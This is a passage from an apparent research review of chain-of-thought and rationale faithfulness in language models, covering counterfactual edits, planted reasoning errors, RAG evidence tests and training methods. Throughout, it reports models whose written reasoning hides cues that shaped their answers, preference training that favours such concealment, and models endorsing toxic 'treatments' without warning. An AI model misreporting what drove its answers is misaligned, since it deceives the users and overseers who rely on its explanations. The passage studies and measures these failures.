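| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 40.7 | 21.4 | 17.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.7 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 10.0 |

For every model, changing the article had more effect than rewording the question, so the models were responding to more than the wording. But when the correct answers differed, the models changed their verdicts in only about a fifth to a half of cases. They did so in 33.3% to 66.7% of the Supreme Court cases and 50.0% to 66.7% of the contracts, where each model had only 10 to 12 usable agreements.

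An unchanged verdict in this sample means that one of the two answers was wrong, but the model may have misread the facts rather than ignored the law. A rough calculation helps here. If a model considers the article but makes independent mistakes, and is right on each question with probability $p$, its verdicts differ when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{expected rate of change} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

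Qwen3-14B was right on 82.8% of the ordinary human-rights cases, which gives an expected rate of 72%, but the actual rate was 51.9%. All five models fall below their expected rates on both the human-rights and the Supreme Court cases, although Llama-3.1-8B is close on the human-rights cases (53% against an expected 57%). This supports Sadhu and colleagues' conclusion, but the calculation takes each model's accuracy from a different sample and assumes that accuracy is the same for both questions.

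The placeholder results are less clear. In three of ten comparisons, including two in the table, a placeholder changed the verdict more often than a real authority did. Sadhu and colleagues say this leaves open how many of the verdict changes come from altering the prompt in any way. The problem may be smaller than it looks, because "violation" was the correct answer in half the cases in the main sample, and "no violation" is a sensible answer about an article that doesn't exist.

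With 30 cases, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Only one of 30 comparisons between pairs of models showed a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, so the audit cannot be used to rank the models. It also shows no clear benefit from model size. Llama-3.3-70B changed its verdict in 76.7% of the Supreme Court cases, the highest rate in the audit, but in only 40.0% of the human-rights cases.

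Answers changed least often on CaseHOLD, but this is weak evidence of unfaithfulness. Replacing a case name with "Doe v. Roe" leaves the passage and the five options unchanged, so the correct option normally stays the same. Qwen3-8B kept its choice in all 18 usable cases, as a careful reader would. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the name may be redundant. A stronger test would change what the earlier case decided.

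They also tried to find when each model settled on its verdict, by converting its internal vectors into a provisional verdict at the end of every sentence. No model settled before it first named the authority. But the models usually named it in their opening sentence, so the method had almost no chance of detecting an earlier decision.

### Removing and contradicting the documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents and the model answers from them. Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, tests whether the answer responds to changes in those documents. There are 40 questions, each with four sets of documents. For the year of the Sichuan earthquake, they are:

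- **Sufficient**: one passage gives the year as 2008. The model should answer "2008" and cite the passage.
- **Noisy**: the same passage appears among unrelated ones about Beyoncé and *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The answer should stay the same.
- **Insufficient**: only the unrelated passages remain. The model should decline to answer.
- **Conflicting**: one passage says 2008 and another says 2010. The model should report the conflict.

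Deswal ran three models with two prompts, which produced 960 outputs. The plain prompt asked for an answer with citations and allowed the model to decline or report a conflict. The other prompt added an explicit rule that the model must first classify the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting.

| Model and prompt | Correct answers when the evidence supports one | Declines when support is missing | Reports a conflict | Right on all four sets |
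|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain | 73.8% | 100% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, rule | 73.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 70.0% | 100% | 70.0% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rule | 85.0% | 90.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, plain | 91.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, rule | 91.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 87.5% |

The rule made the two open models much less reliable across the four sets, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005 for Qwen and 0.007 for Llama). Gemini's results under the two prompts differed on a single question. Qwen was equally accurate under both prompts when the evidence supported an answer, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the change.

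When the support was missing, Qwen, one of the two open models, often reported a conflict between documents that didn't disagree. Llama, the other, answered 77.5% of the questions whose documents conflicted as if there were no conflict. A likely explanation is that the rule added a classification step, and a wrong classification led to the wrong action. The rule is a prompt, so it doesn't force the model to classify correctly. Developers who add such a step for readability should test whether it changes the model's behaviour.

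With the plain prompt, every model declined to answer once the support was gone, so having a relevant document mattered. But EviScope doesn't show where "2008" came from. A model might remember the year from training and use the passage only to decide whether to answer. Testing for this would require a set whose only relevant passage gives a different year, and none of the four sets meets that condition.

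### Editing a checklist or a calculation

Some developers make a model fill in a checklist before it decides, partly so that a user can correct the decision by correcting the checklist. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether this works with twelve open models of 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into an answer, so every edit has exactly one correct result. The test has four steps:

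1. The model reads the task, then writes the intermediate text and an answer.
2. If the intermediate text is correct, the researchers change part of it. If it is wrong, they replace it with a correct version.
3. They put the edited text at the start of the model's reply and leave the original task in the prompt.
4. The model writes only the final answer, which they compare with the answer that follows from the edited text.

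In one example, Qwen-3 8B graded a chemistry answer with a checklist, giving one point for each of seven ticked items. When Somov and colleagues unticked one item, the model correctly lowered the grade from 7 to 6. In a programming example, the code adds 1 to the input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives an intermediate value of 4 and an answer of 8. If the researchers change the 4 to a 7, the model should answer 14, even though the 7 contradicts the code.

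The table gives results for Qwen-3 8B on all four tasks. Each score is the share of answers that matched the intermediate text:

| Task | Intermediate text | Own text | Edited text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading chemistry answers) | Checklist | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| AVeriTeC (checking claims) | Checklist | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| TabFact (checking claims against a table) | Logical query | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
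| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | Record of each step | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Somov and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by how far the score for both falls below the score for the model's own text. This exaggerates the effect of the edits, because a model has to succeed twice to count toward the score for both. That score can't be higher than the score for the model's own text, and it will usually be lower even if editing makes no difference.

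Comparing scores before and after the edit is fairer and gives a more mixed result. Qwen-3 8B followed the edited text less often than its own when checking claims and predicting program outputs, but more often on the other two tasks. Across all twelve models, the average fell from 0.63 to 0.58 on the chemistry answers and from 0.70 to 0.55 on AVeriTeC.

The drop on AVeriTeC may occur partly because the model can still read the original evidence, which contradicts the edited checklist. The printed instructions also tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist but don't state how to combine the items, so the model has to infer the rule from worked examples. For the programming task, Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models skip the written steps and compute the answer directly from the code.

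The failures largely disappeared when the model passed its checklist, query or written steps to a program that computed the answer. This is the arrangement that makes an answer depend on the text by construction, and the experiment gives an estimate of its cost. Average accuracy across the twelve models changed as follows:

| Task | Model gives the answer | Program computes the answer |
|---|---|---|
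| RiceChem | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| TabFact | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| CRUXEval | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The losses probably arise because a model can sometimes reach the right answer despite a mistake in its intermediate text, while the program has to follow the mistake. On AVeriTeC, requiring a checklist lowered accuracy even without the program, from an average of 0.82 to 0.61 among the eleven models tested both ways.

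Somov and colleagues also told the models that someone might edit the checklist and that they should trust it over the original evidence. The strongest version of this instruction raised the largest model's score for both from 0.70 to 0.86 on the chemistry answers but lowered it from 0.10 to 0.01 on AVeriTeC.

Training worked better than instructions. The training used pairs of replies, one that followed an edit and one that kept the old answer, and taught two models to prefer the first. Qwen-3 8B's score for both rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on the chemistry answers. On AVeriTeC, its accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92, but its score for both hardly changed (0.31 before and 0.29 after), so the large gain in accuracy did not make it any better at following edits.

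### Planting a mistake in free-text reasoning

No fixed rule turns free-text reasoning into an answer, so *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) plants reasoning that leads to a specific wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for each of the benchmark's 7,186 problems, which cover seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. The researchers insert this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue.

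The result counts as faithful if it meets three conditions:

- In the original run, the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion.
- In the altered run, the planted argument, the new reasoning and the answer also support the same conclusion, or the model explains why it departs from what came before.
- The model's new reasoning or its answer reaches a different conclusion from the one in the original run.

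The analysis includes only problems where the planted argument contradicts the model's original conclusion. In most tasks, o3 also judges which conclusion each part supports, and its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators (F1 of 0.95).

Across twelve open models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Individual models ranged from 26.1% faithful for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. The average score was 24.2% for code and 28.1% for mathematics, but 70.2% for legal questions. Most failures came from the second condition.

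The main difficulty in interpreting these scores is that a model can fail by recovering from the planted mistake. Suppose the inserted text says 7 × 8 = 54, and the model uses 56 without mentioning the error and gets the right answer. Han and colleagues count this as unfaithful because the written reasoning no longer leads to the answer. That is a problem for a reader who wants to check the steps. But the researchers introduced the mistake, and the model was right not to rely on it.

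A model that openly points out the error and returns to its original conclusion also fails the third condition, if the condition is taken literally. Low scores in mathematics and code may therefore partly reflect an ability to correct mistakes. They don't measure how often a model's unedited reasoning is unfaithful, and Han and colleagues report that contradictions in the original runs were comparatively rare.

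Han and colleagues also found that scores fell after reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. MiMo-7B scored 60.1% after training on example responses and 46.3% after the further reinforcement learning, while Olmo-3-7B fell from 61.4% to 50.9%. Han and colleagues suggest that these rewards encourage correct answers without coherent reasoning. The trained models may instead have become better at recovering from a false start, and the overall scores are consistent with both explanations.

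Accuracy could not replace the faithfulness test, because its correlation with faithfulness was 0.09 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.31) after Han and colleagues controlled for differences between models and tasks.

The form of the planted text can matter too. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, warns that studies which corrupt a chain of thought can reach wrong conclusions because of how the chain ends. For example, if the planted text ends by stating an answer, a model may copy that answer without using any of the earlier steps.

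Outsiders can't easily run this kind of test on closed models. Companies often block direct edits to a model's reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the planted argument into the conversation instead, models frequently treated it as something the user had said.

### When following the evidence is unsafe

These audits mostly reward a model for following whatever evidence the tester supplies. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) examined the risk of this using 203 medical questions, each comparing two treatments based on clinical trial reports. They created 809 altered versions by replacing one treatment's name throughout the question and reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas.

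The study tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Each model had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or that the answer was uncertain. Models chose "uncertain" more often without the trial reports, but with the reports they mostly answered as they would have for the real treatment. Even when the prompt told them to be sceptical, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was 13 or more percentage points higher than on the original questions.

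The reasoning rarely contained a warning. When the prompt included the reports, up to 80% of the outputs about dangerous substances showed no sign that anything was wrong. One model's output compared results for the "ladder" group with those for the standard group without raising any concern. Another model's output suggested that a SIM card might be some kind of flat, absorbable material. In a rare exception, a third model's output stated that cocaine would not be part of a treatment for HIV and questioned the article.

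The edits changed the name of the treatment but not the trial results, so "higher" could still be an accurate summary of the documents. A counterfactual test that checked only whether the answer followed the documents would count this as a success. But a user could take the summary as medical advice. A safer response would report what the documents claim and warn that the claim is implausible or the substance is toxic. The multiple-choice format left little room for such a warning, but Mo and colleagues found much the same behaviour when models could answer freely.

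They tried two remedies on two open models. In one, a separate model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence. In the other, the tested model first answered from its own knowledge and then received that answer along with the reports. With both remedies, the models recognized the problem more often in their reasoning and answered "uncertain" slightly more often, but they still tended to accept the evidence, even when told in the prompt what was wrong with it.

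## Experiments that train the answer to depend on the rationale

A model that writes its rationale before its answer may still decide first and then write a rationale to match. *VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) points out that training on good rationales doesn't prevent this, because a model can learn to produce the right rationale and the right decision from the same input without either depending on the other.

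Researchers have tried to close this gap in two ways. Suppose the model labels the film review positive because of the word "but", while its rationale cites the acting. One kind of training would make the label depend on the acting. The other would make the rationale cite the word "but" instead. Both would make the rationale more faithful, but only the first would change how the model reaches its answers.

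### Checking the rationale with a program

In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) train a model to write a rationale followed by an inline claim, a short statement that a program can check. For example, after explaining a piece of code, the model might claim that the code's running time grows with the square of the input's length. A program called the verifier supplies the correct value.

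They also add a small classifier, the consistency head, which averages the model's vectors at the positions of the rationale and predicts the verifier's value from the result. The total loss is:

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda_{\text{claim}} L_{\text{claim}} + \lambda_{\text{cons}} L_{\text{cons}}$$

The middle term trains the written claim. The last term trains the head and the layers below it, so the model learns to store the verifier's value in the rationale's vectors. Ananthula and Kumarappan reason that a rationale whose vectors lack this value cannot explain the claim. They call the head's accuracy "coupling".

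To test whether the claim depends on these vectors, they use activation patching on an artificial task with eight possible states:

1. They run the model on a text about state A and save the vectors at the rationale's positions after the first layer.
2. They run it on a text about state B, but replace the vectors at the rationale's positions with the saved ones.
3. They check whether the model now writes the claim for A or for B.

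Models trained with the consistency head switched to the claim for A in 73% to 89% of 64 pairs, compared with 31% for a model trained without it. Both kinds of model wrote the correct claim every time on unaltered texts, so the extra dependence did not reduce accuracy. But the test shows only that the claim depended on the vectors at those positions. Attention in the first layer could have copied information there from the rest of the text, so the claim may have depended less on the words of the rationale than these rates suggest.

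The code task shows how far the vectors and the words can differ. The model read a function, wrote an explanation and then made 12 kinds of claim about it. Average coupling was 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without the head's loss, but the explanations described unrelated algorithms. For selection sort, a model correctly claimed that the running time grows with the square of the input's length, but its explanation described adding up a list in a single pass, with a running time proportional to the length. In a repeat with GPT-2, the explanations gave the right running time in about 18% of the cases reviewed, below the 33% expected by chance.

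This failure is partly due to the experiment's design. Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the model on explanations that belonged to other pieces of code, so the next-token loss rewarded the wrong text. They tested whether the consistency loss would correct this, and it did not, even when they raised its weight from 1 to 10,000. They argue that no weight could work, because the loss acts on the vectors and not on the words. That claim is slightly too strong, since the vectors and the words depend on the same network parameters. But the head was already perfect after one pass through the training data, so the consistency loss had almost nothing left to improve. A model can therefore score perfectly when information is read from its rationale's vectors and still write useless text. The result does not show how often a model trained on correct explanations would fail in this way.

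One variant blocked the direct route from the code to the claim by letting the claim attend only to the explanation, but this did not help either. Coupling was perfect and 80% of the claims were correct, but none of the 20 explanations reviewed described the code correctly. A faulty decoder garbled some of the text in these early runs, so the count is weak evidence. But the design did leave an indirect route open, because the explanation's positions could still attend to the code.

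The effect on task accuracy varied. In one task, GPT-2 predicted whether Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, would accept a given proof. When the head covered only the rationale, it was always correct, but the model's written verdict was correct in 64% of cases, compared with 52.5% without the head's loss. When the head covered the whole text, the written verdict was correct in 99% of cases. The rationales came from a fixed set of sentences about good and bad proofs, so the head only had to distinguish the two kinds.

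### Training the answer to follow an altered rationale

Another approach puts a changed rationale in front of the model and trains it to give the answer that follows. This is the counterfactual test turned into training data. In 2023, Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *SCOTT*, used it to train a small model on rationales written by a larger one:

1. The large model, GPT-NeoX with 20 billion parameters, receives a question with its correct answer and writes a rationale.
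2. It receives the same question with a wrong answer and writes a rationale for that.
3. The small model, a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters, learns to write the correct rationale and then the correct answer.
4. The small model also receives the rationale for the wrong answer and learns to give the wrong answer after it.

One question asks whether black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat. The correct answer is no, because the wildcat does not hunt them. The altered rationale states that the wildcat does hunt them, and the small model must answer yes. Since the same question has two answers in the training data, the model can't learn to answer from the question alone. In step 4 the model is trained only on the answer, so it doesn't learn to write the false rationale.

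To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues had another model predict the small model's answers, with and without the rationale. The score is the gain in that model's accuracy, in percentage points. The table shows the effect of adding step 4:

| Dataset | Faithfulness without step 4 | Faithfulness with step 4 | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (everyday knowledge) | 16.0 | 17.9 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
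| StrategyQA (yes/no questions with implicit steps) | 20.8 | 29.4 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| CREAK (checking claims) | 17.5 | 21.9 | 80.2 | 78.5 |
| QASC (combining facts) | 42.7 | 45.3 | 64.0 | 63.5 |

Accuracy changed by less than two points. Faithfulness rose on all four datasets, but the gain depended on the quality of the rationales. For the results in the table, the large model wrote rationales by favouring words that were more likely given the correct answer than given a wrong one. When it instead chose the most probable word each time, step 4 gave no improvement on CREAK or QASC.

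This score measures how well a rationale predicts the answer, so a model that computed its answer first and then wrote a matching rationale would also score well. Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that correcting the rationales improved the small model's answers more after this training than without it. But every altered example carried a keyword marking it as counterfactual, so the model could have learned to follow the rationale closely only when the keyword was present.

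Xiao and Dang test the answer's dependence on the rationale in a model that decides whether a speech recording is genuine or synthetic. The model first writes a rationale by filling in fixed fields, which include the recording conditions, measurements such as the noise level, the times of any synthetic passages and the probable type of generator. The decision is "synthetic" if the rationale names at least one synthetic passage and "genuine" otherwise.

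In 20% of the rationale examples, they reversed the field for synthetic passages, replacing a passage with "none" or "none" with a passage. They trained only the decision that came after it. Then they tried edits that had not appeared in training:

- When they reversed the field in new wording, the decision followed in 99.5% of cases, compared with 73.8% for a model trained without reversed examples.
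- When they inserted a synthetic passage, the decision followed in 100% of cases.
- When they contradicted the measurements or the recording conditions, which should not affect the decision, it stayed the same in 100% of cases.

This is strong evidence that the decision depends on the right field and not on the others. The 73.8% shows that ordinary training on such a regular rule had already created much of this dependence. The task is unusually favourable because a single field determines the answer. The edits were new in form but still concerned that field.

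The test also doesn't show where the content of the field comes from. On two sets of recordings with many short synthetic passages, the times in the rationale matched the true times poorly (0.25 and 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match), but 91% and 92% of the decisions were still right. The decision requires only that the rationale name some passage, so the model could recognise a fake from the recording as a whole and then name a passage to fit that decision. The rationale would then encode a decision the model had already made, as can happen in select-then-predict.

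Writing the rationale first helped accuracy most on unfamiliar or partly synthetic recordings. On speech with a few edited words, the model caught 99.6% of the fakes after writing a rationale and 78.4% when it answered directly. For recordings from generators absent from its training data, the figures were 97.4% and 85.8%. On a large standard benchmark, they were 97.0% and 97.6%. The same trained model produced both figures in each pair, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reversed examples on accuracy.

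Dependence on the rationale can also lower accuracy. The model's second task is to judge whether two recordings come from the same system. One early version compared their general attributes before giving a verdict, and it tended to answer "same source" whenever the attributes matched. It was right on only 31% of pairs from different systems with the same attributes, while a version that gave the verdict first was right on 67%. The order does not fully explain this gap, because a later verdict-first version scored 42%.

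Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DeFacto*, apply a similar idea to images, but they alter the evidence and not the rationale. Their model draws boxes around the relevant parts of an image, writes its reasoning and then answers. For the question "What does his shirt say?", training uses three versions of the image:

- With the whole image visible, the model should read the shirt.
- With the shirt hidden, it should answer "unknown".
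- With irrelevant parts hidden, it should still read the shirt. This keeps the model from answering "unknown" whenever something is covered.

The training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and a formula scores them:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{format}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{boxes}}$$

When the evidence is hidden, the model loses points for guessing, and more for guessing correctly, because a correct answer must have come from somewhere other than the evidence. The last term rewards boxes that overlap with the evidence.

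This training makes the answer depend on the shirt and makes the box surround the shirt, but the reward does not measure whether the answer depends on the box. The model could read the shirt and draw the box separately. Xu and colleagues report higher accuracy than strong earlier models and closer agreement between evidence and answer. Penalizing correct guesses removes some flexibility, since an ordinary model can often fill in a hidden detail from general knowledge. That tradeoff is reasonable if users want answers based only on what the image shows.

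### Reporting what changed the answer

A model can also learn to report which parts of the input it relies on without changing how it relies on them. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, train models to do this with a method called CREDIT. The model receives a question along with outside information, such as a user's suggestion, and ends its response with a line that names the information it relied on or says "none". The model's own behaviour determines the correct content of that line.

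Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and suggests Sydney. Zhou and colleagues sample the model's answer with the suggestion in the prompt, then sample four more answers without it. They count how many of the four agree with the suggestion, and call this number $c$:

| Answer with the suggestion | Answers of "Sydney" without it ($c$) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0 or 1 | Influential |
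| Sydney | 2 | Unclear, so not used |
| Sydney | 3 or 4 | Not influential |
| Canberra | Any number | Not influential |

The rule allows one exception in four because sampled answers vary. It does not use the correct answer, so if the user had suggested Canberra and the model had answered Canberra only when given the suggestion, the label would also have been "influential".

Zhou and colleagues then replace the final line with one that matches the label. They leave the reasoning and the answer as the model wrote them, and fine-tune the model on the result. The score is balanced accuracy:

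$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of influential items named} + \text{share of other items not named}\right)$$

A model that always names the suggestion scores 0.50, and so does one that never names it. Eleven frontier models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of those that were not influential, so its reports were weak evidence of which suggestions were influential. GPT-5.5 named 55% and 23%, respectively.

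Training improved all four open models. The last two columns show how often their answers were correct when the user's suggestion was wrong and when it was right:

| Model | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after | Correct answers, wrong suggestion | Correct answers, right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 59% → 57% | 87% → 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 67% → 69% | 90% → 93% |
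| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 23% → 23% | 78% → 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 40% → 40% | 74% → 87% |

The last two columns show no clear loss of accuracy. Accuracy was still much lower after a wrong suggestion than after a right one, so the training changed what the models reported without removing the suggestions' influence on their answers.

Balanced accuracy makes the improvement look larger than it is. A simple rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores 0.76 to 0.89 without any knowledge of the model, because models seldom give the suggested wrong answer on their own. The rule scores exactly 0.50 on the harder cases, where the answer agrees with the suggestion. Qwen3-8B went from 0.49 to 0.77 on these cases, which is a better measure of what it learned. The frontier models were tested on a larger set, on which Qwen3-8B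 went from 0.53 to 0.79 and still did better than all eleven.

It matters a lot where a model is trained to acknowledge an influence. Zhou and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to mention influential suggestions in its reasoning. Its reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final line stayed at 0.50. This may have been because the training examples kept the model's original final line, which was usually "none", but the result was the same when they left that line out of the training loss. A user who saw only the answer and the final line would have learned nothing from the better reasoning.

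The new reports can also conflict with the reasoning. Models often draft the final line while they reason. Among responses that contained a draft, the share whose final line contradicted it rose from 2% before CREDIT training to 26% after. The final line is more accurate on average, but in those cases a reader who sees both would find two different accounts of the same answer.

The skill transfers to some new kinds of information. Zhou and colleagues trained the models on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI system. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 on information in a question's metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 on claims of expertise, although the model had trained on neither. These gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08 when the wording changed. Accuracy barely improved, from 0.62 to 0.63, on notes in the system prompt, where a developer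 puts general instructions. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the accuracy of reports on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to name only a suggestion or nothing.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, work on the reasoning itself. They start from pairs of questions that are identical except for a cue in one of them, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The training proceeds like this:

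1. The model answers both versions of the question.
2. A separate language model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. If it is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
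5. Training makes the faithful reasoning more probable and the unfaithful reasoning less so.

With $r^+$ and $y^+$ as a faithful piece of reasoning and its answer, and $r^-$ and $y^-$ as an unfaithful pair, the loss for a question $x$ is:

$$L = -R \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - 0.4\,R \log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big)$$

The weight $R$ depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, relative to predicting from the answer alone. Like CREDIT, the method doesn't penalise the model for relying on the cue. The training data also include answers to the versions without a cue, to keep those answers stable.

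Hase and Potts tested models of up to 235 billion parameters, far larger than those in the other experiments here. With cues, they scored how well the simulator detected the cue's influence:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers detected} \times \text{share of other answers cleared}}$$

A simulator that detected 40% of the influenced answers and correctly identified 90% of the rest as uninfluenced would score 60%. Training raised this score by about 35 points. The gain reflects how much more a reader can learn from the reasoning, not how accurate the model's answers are.

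The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points on more general changes to the question, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely. The reasoning also became no more faithful about dissuading cues, which argue against an answer. A model that had learned to describe what its answers depend on in general should have handled these too. More likely, it learned to mention only cues that point towards an answer. This is still useful for detecting that kind of influence, but a reader can infer very little when the reasoning doesn't mention other influences.

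### Preference training and hidden cues

Most chat models also go through preference training, in which a reward model scores their responses in place of human judges. The reward model receives only the text, so it can't detect whether an explanation matches how the chat model reached its answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) shows how this training can favour explanations that only look right.

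In one of the two tasks, Llama 3.1 8B had to solve a mathematics problem. Its prompt included the solution, in a "Math Book", and an instruction not to use it. Correct responses that admitted using the solution received lower rewards than correct responses that did not mention it. In the other task, the model chose "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned a profession, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

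The reward model first picked the best of 16 responses. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model relied on the book more, because the advantage of having the solution in the prompt shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The evidence is clearer on the pronoun task, where the share of stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4% and the part due to the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Acknowledgements rose too, but only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

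Next, they fine-tuned the model on pairs of responses that the reward model had ranked best and worst. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention the cue and the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the cue was present. They also tried a remedy that uses the same comparison as a training signal. If removing the cue changed the answer, they added a sentence to the response, before the reward model scored it, stating that the model had used the cue. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations, based on the majority of 16 sampled responses:

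| Training | Mathematics | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 14.1 |
| Larger reward model | 33.9 | 25.0 |
| Larger reward model, sentence added after any change | 35.2 | 7.5 |
| Larger reward model, sentence added only if the answer had matched the cue | 32.5 | 11.7 |
| Smaller reward model | 34.0 | 9.8 |
| Smaller reward model, sentence added after any change | 33.6 | 2.4 |
| Smaller reward model, sentence added only if the answer had matched the cue | 31.6 | 3.9 |

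Preference training increased unfaithful explanations in three of the four comparisons, but not with the smaller reward model on pronouns, so the effect depends on what a particular reward model prefers. The remedy worked well on pronouns but made little difference in mathematics, where every trained model still gave unfaithful explanations more often than the untrained one.

Success in the mathematics task means lower accuracy, because the model should do no better than it would without the solution. When Ferreira and colleagues used the remedy to choose among 16 responses, the more selective version removed 41% of the advantage the solution gave, or about 6 points of accuracy.

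The method adds the sentence to every response whose answer changed in the relevant way, even if the response already mentioned the cue. It therefore does little to favor explanations that mention the cue over those that omit it, and mainly discourages the model from using the cue at all. This suits a cue that the model was told to ignore, but not legitimate evidence, such as the praise for the acting in the film review, which the model should both use and report. Developers must also know in advance which cue to remove.
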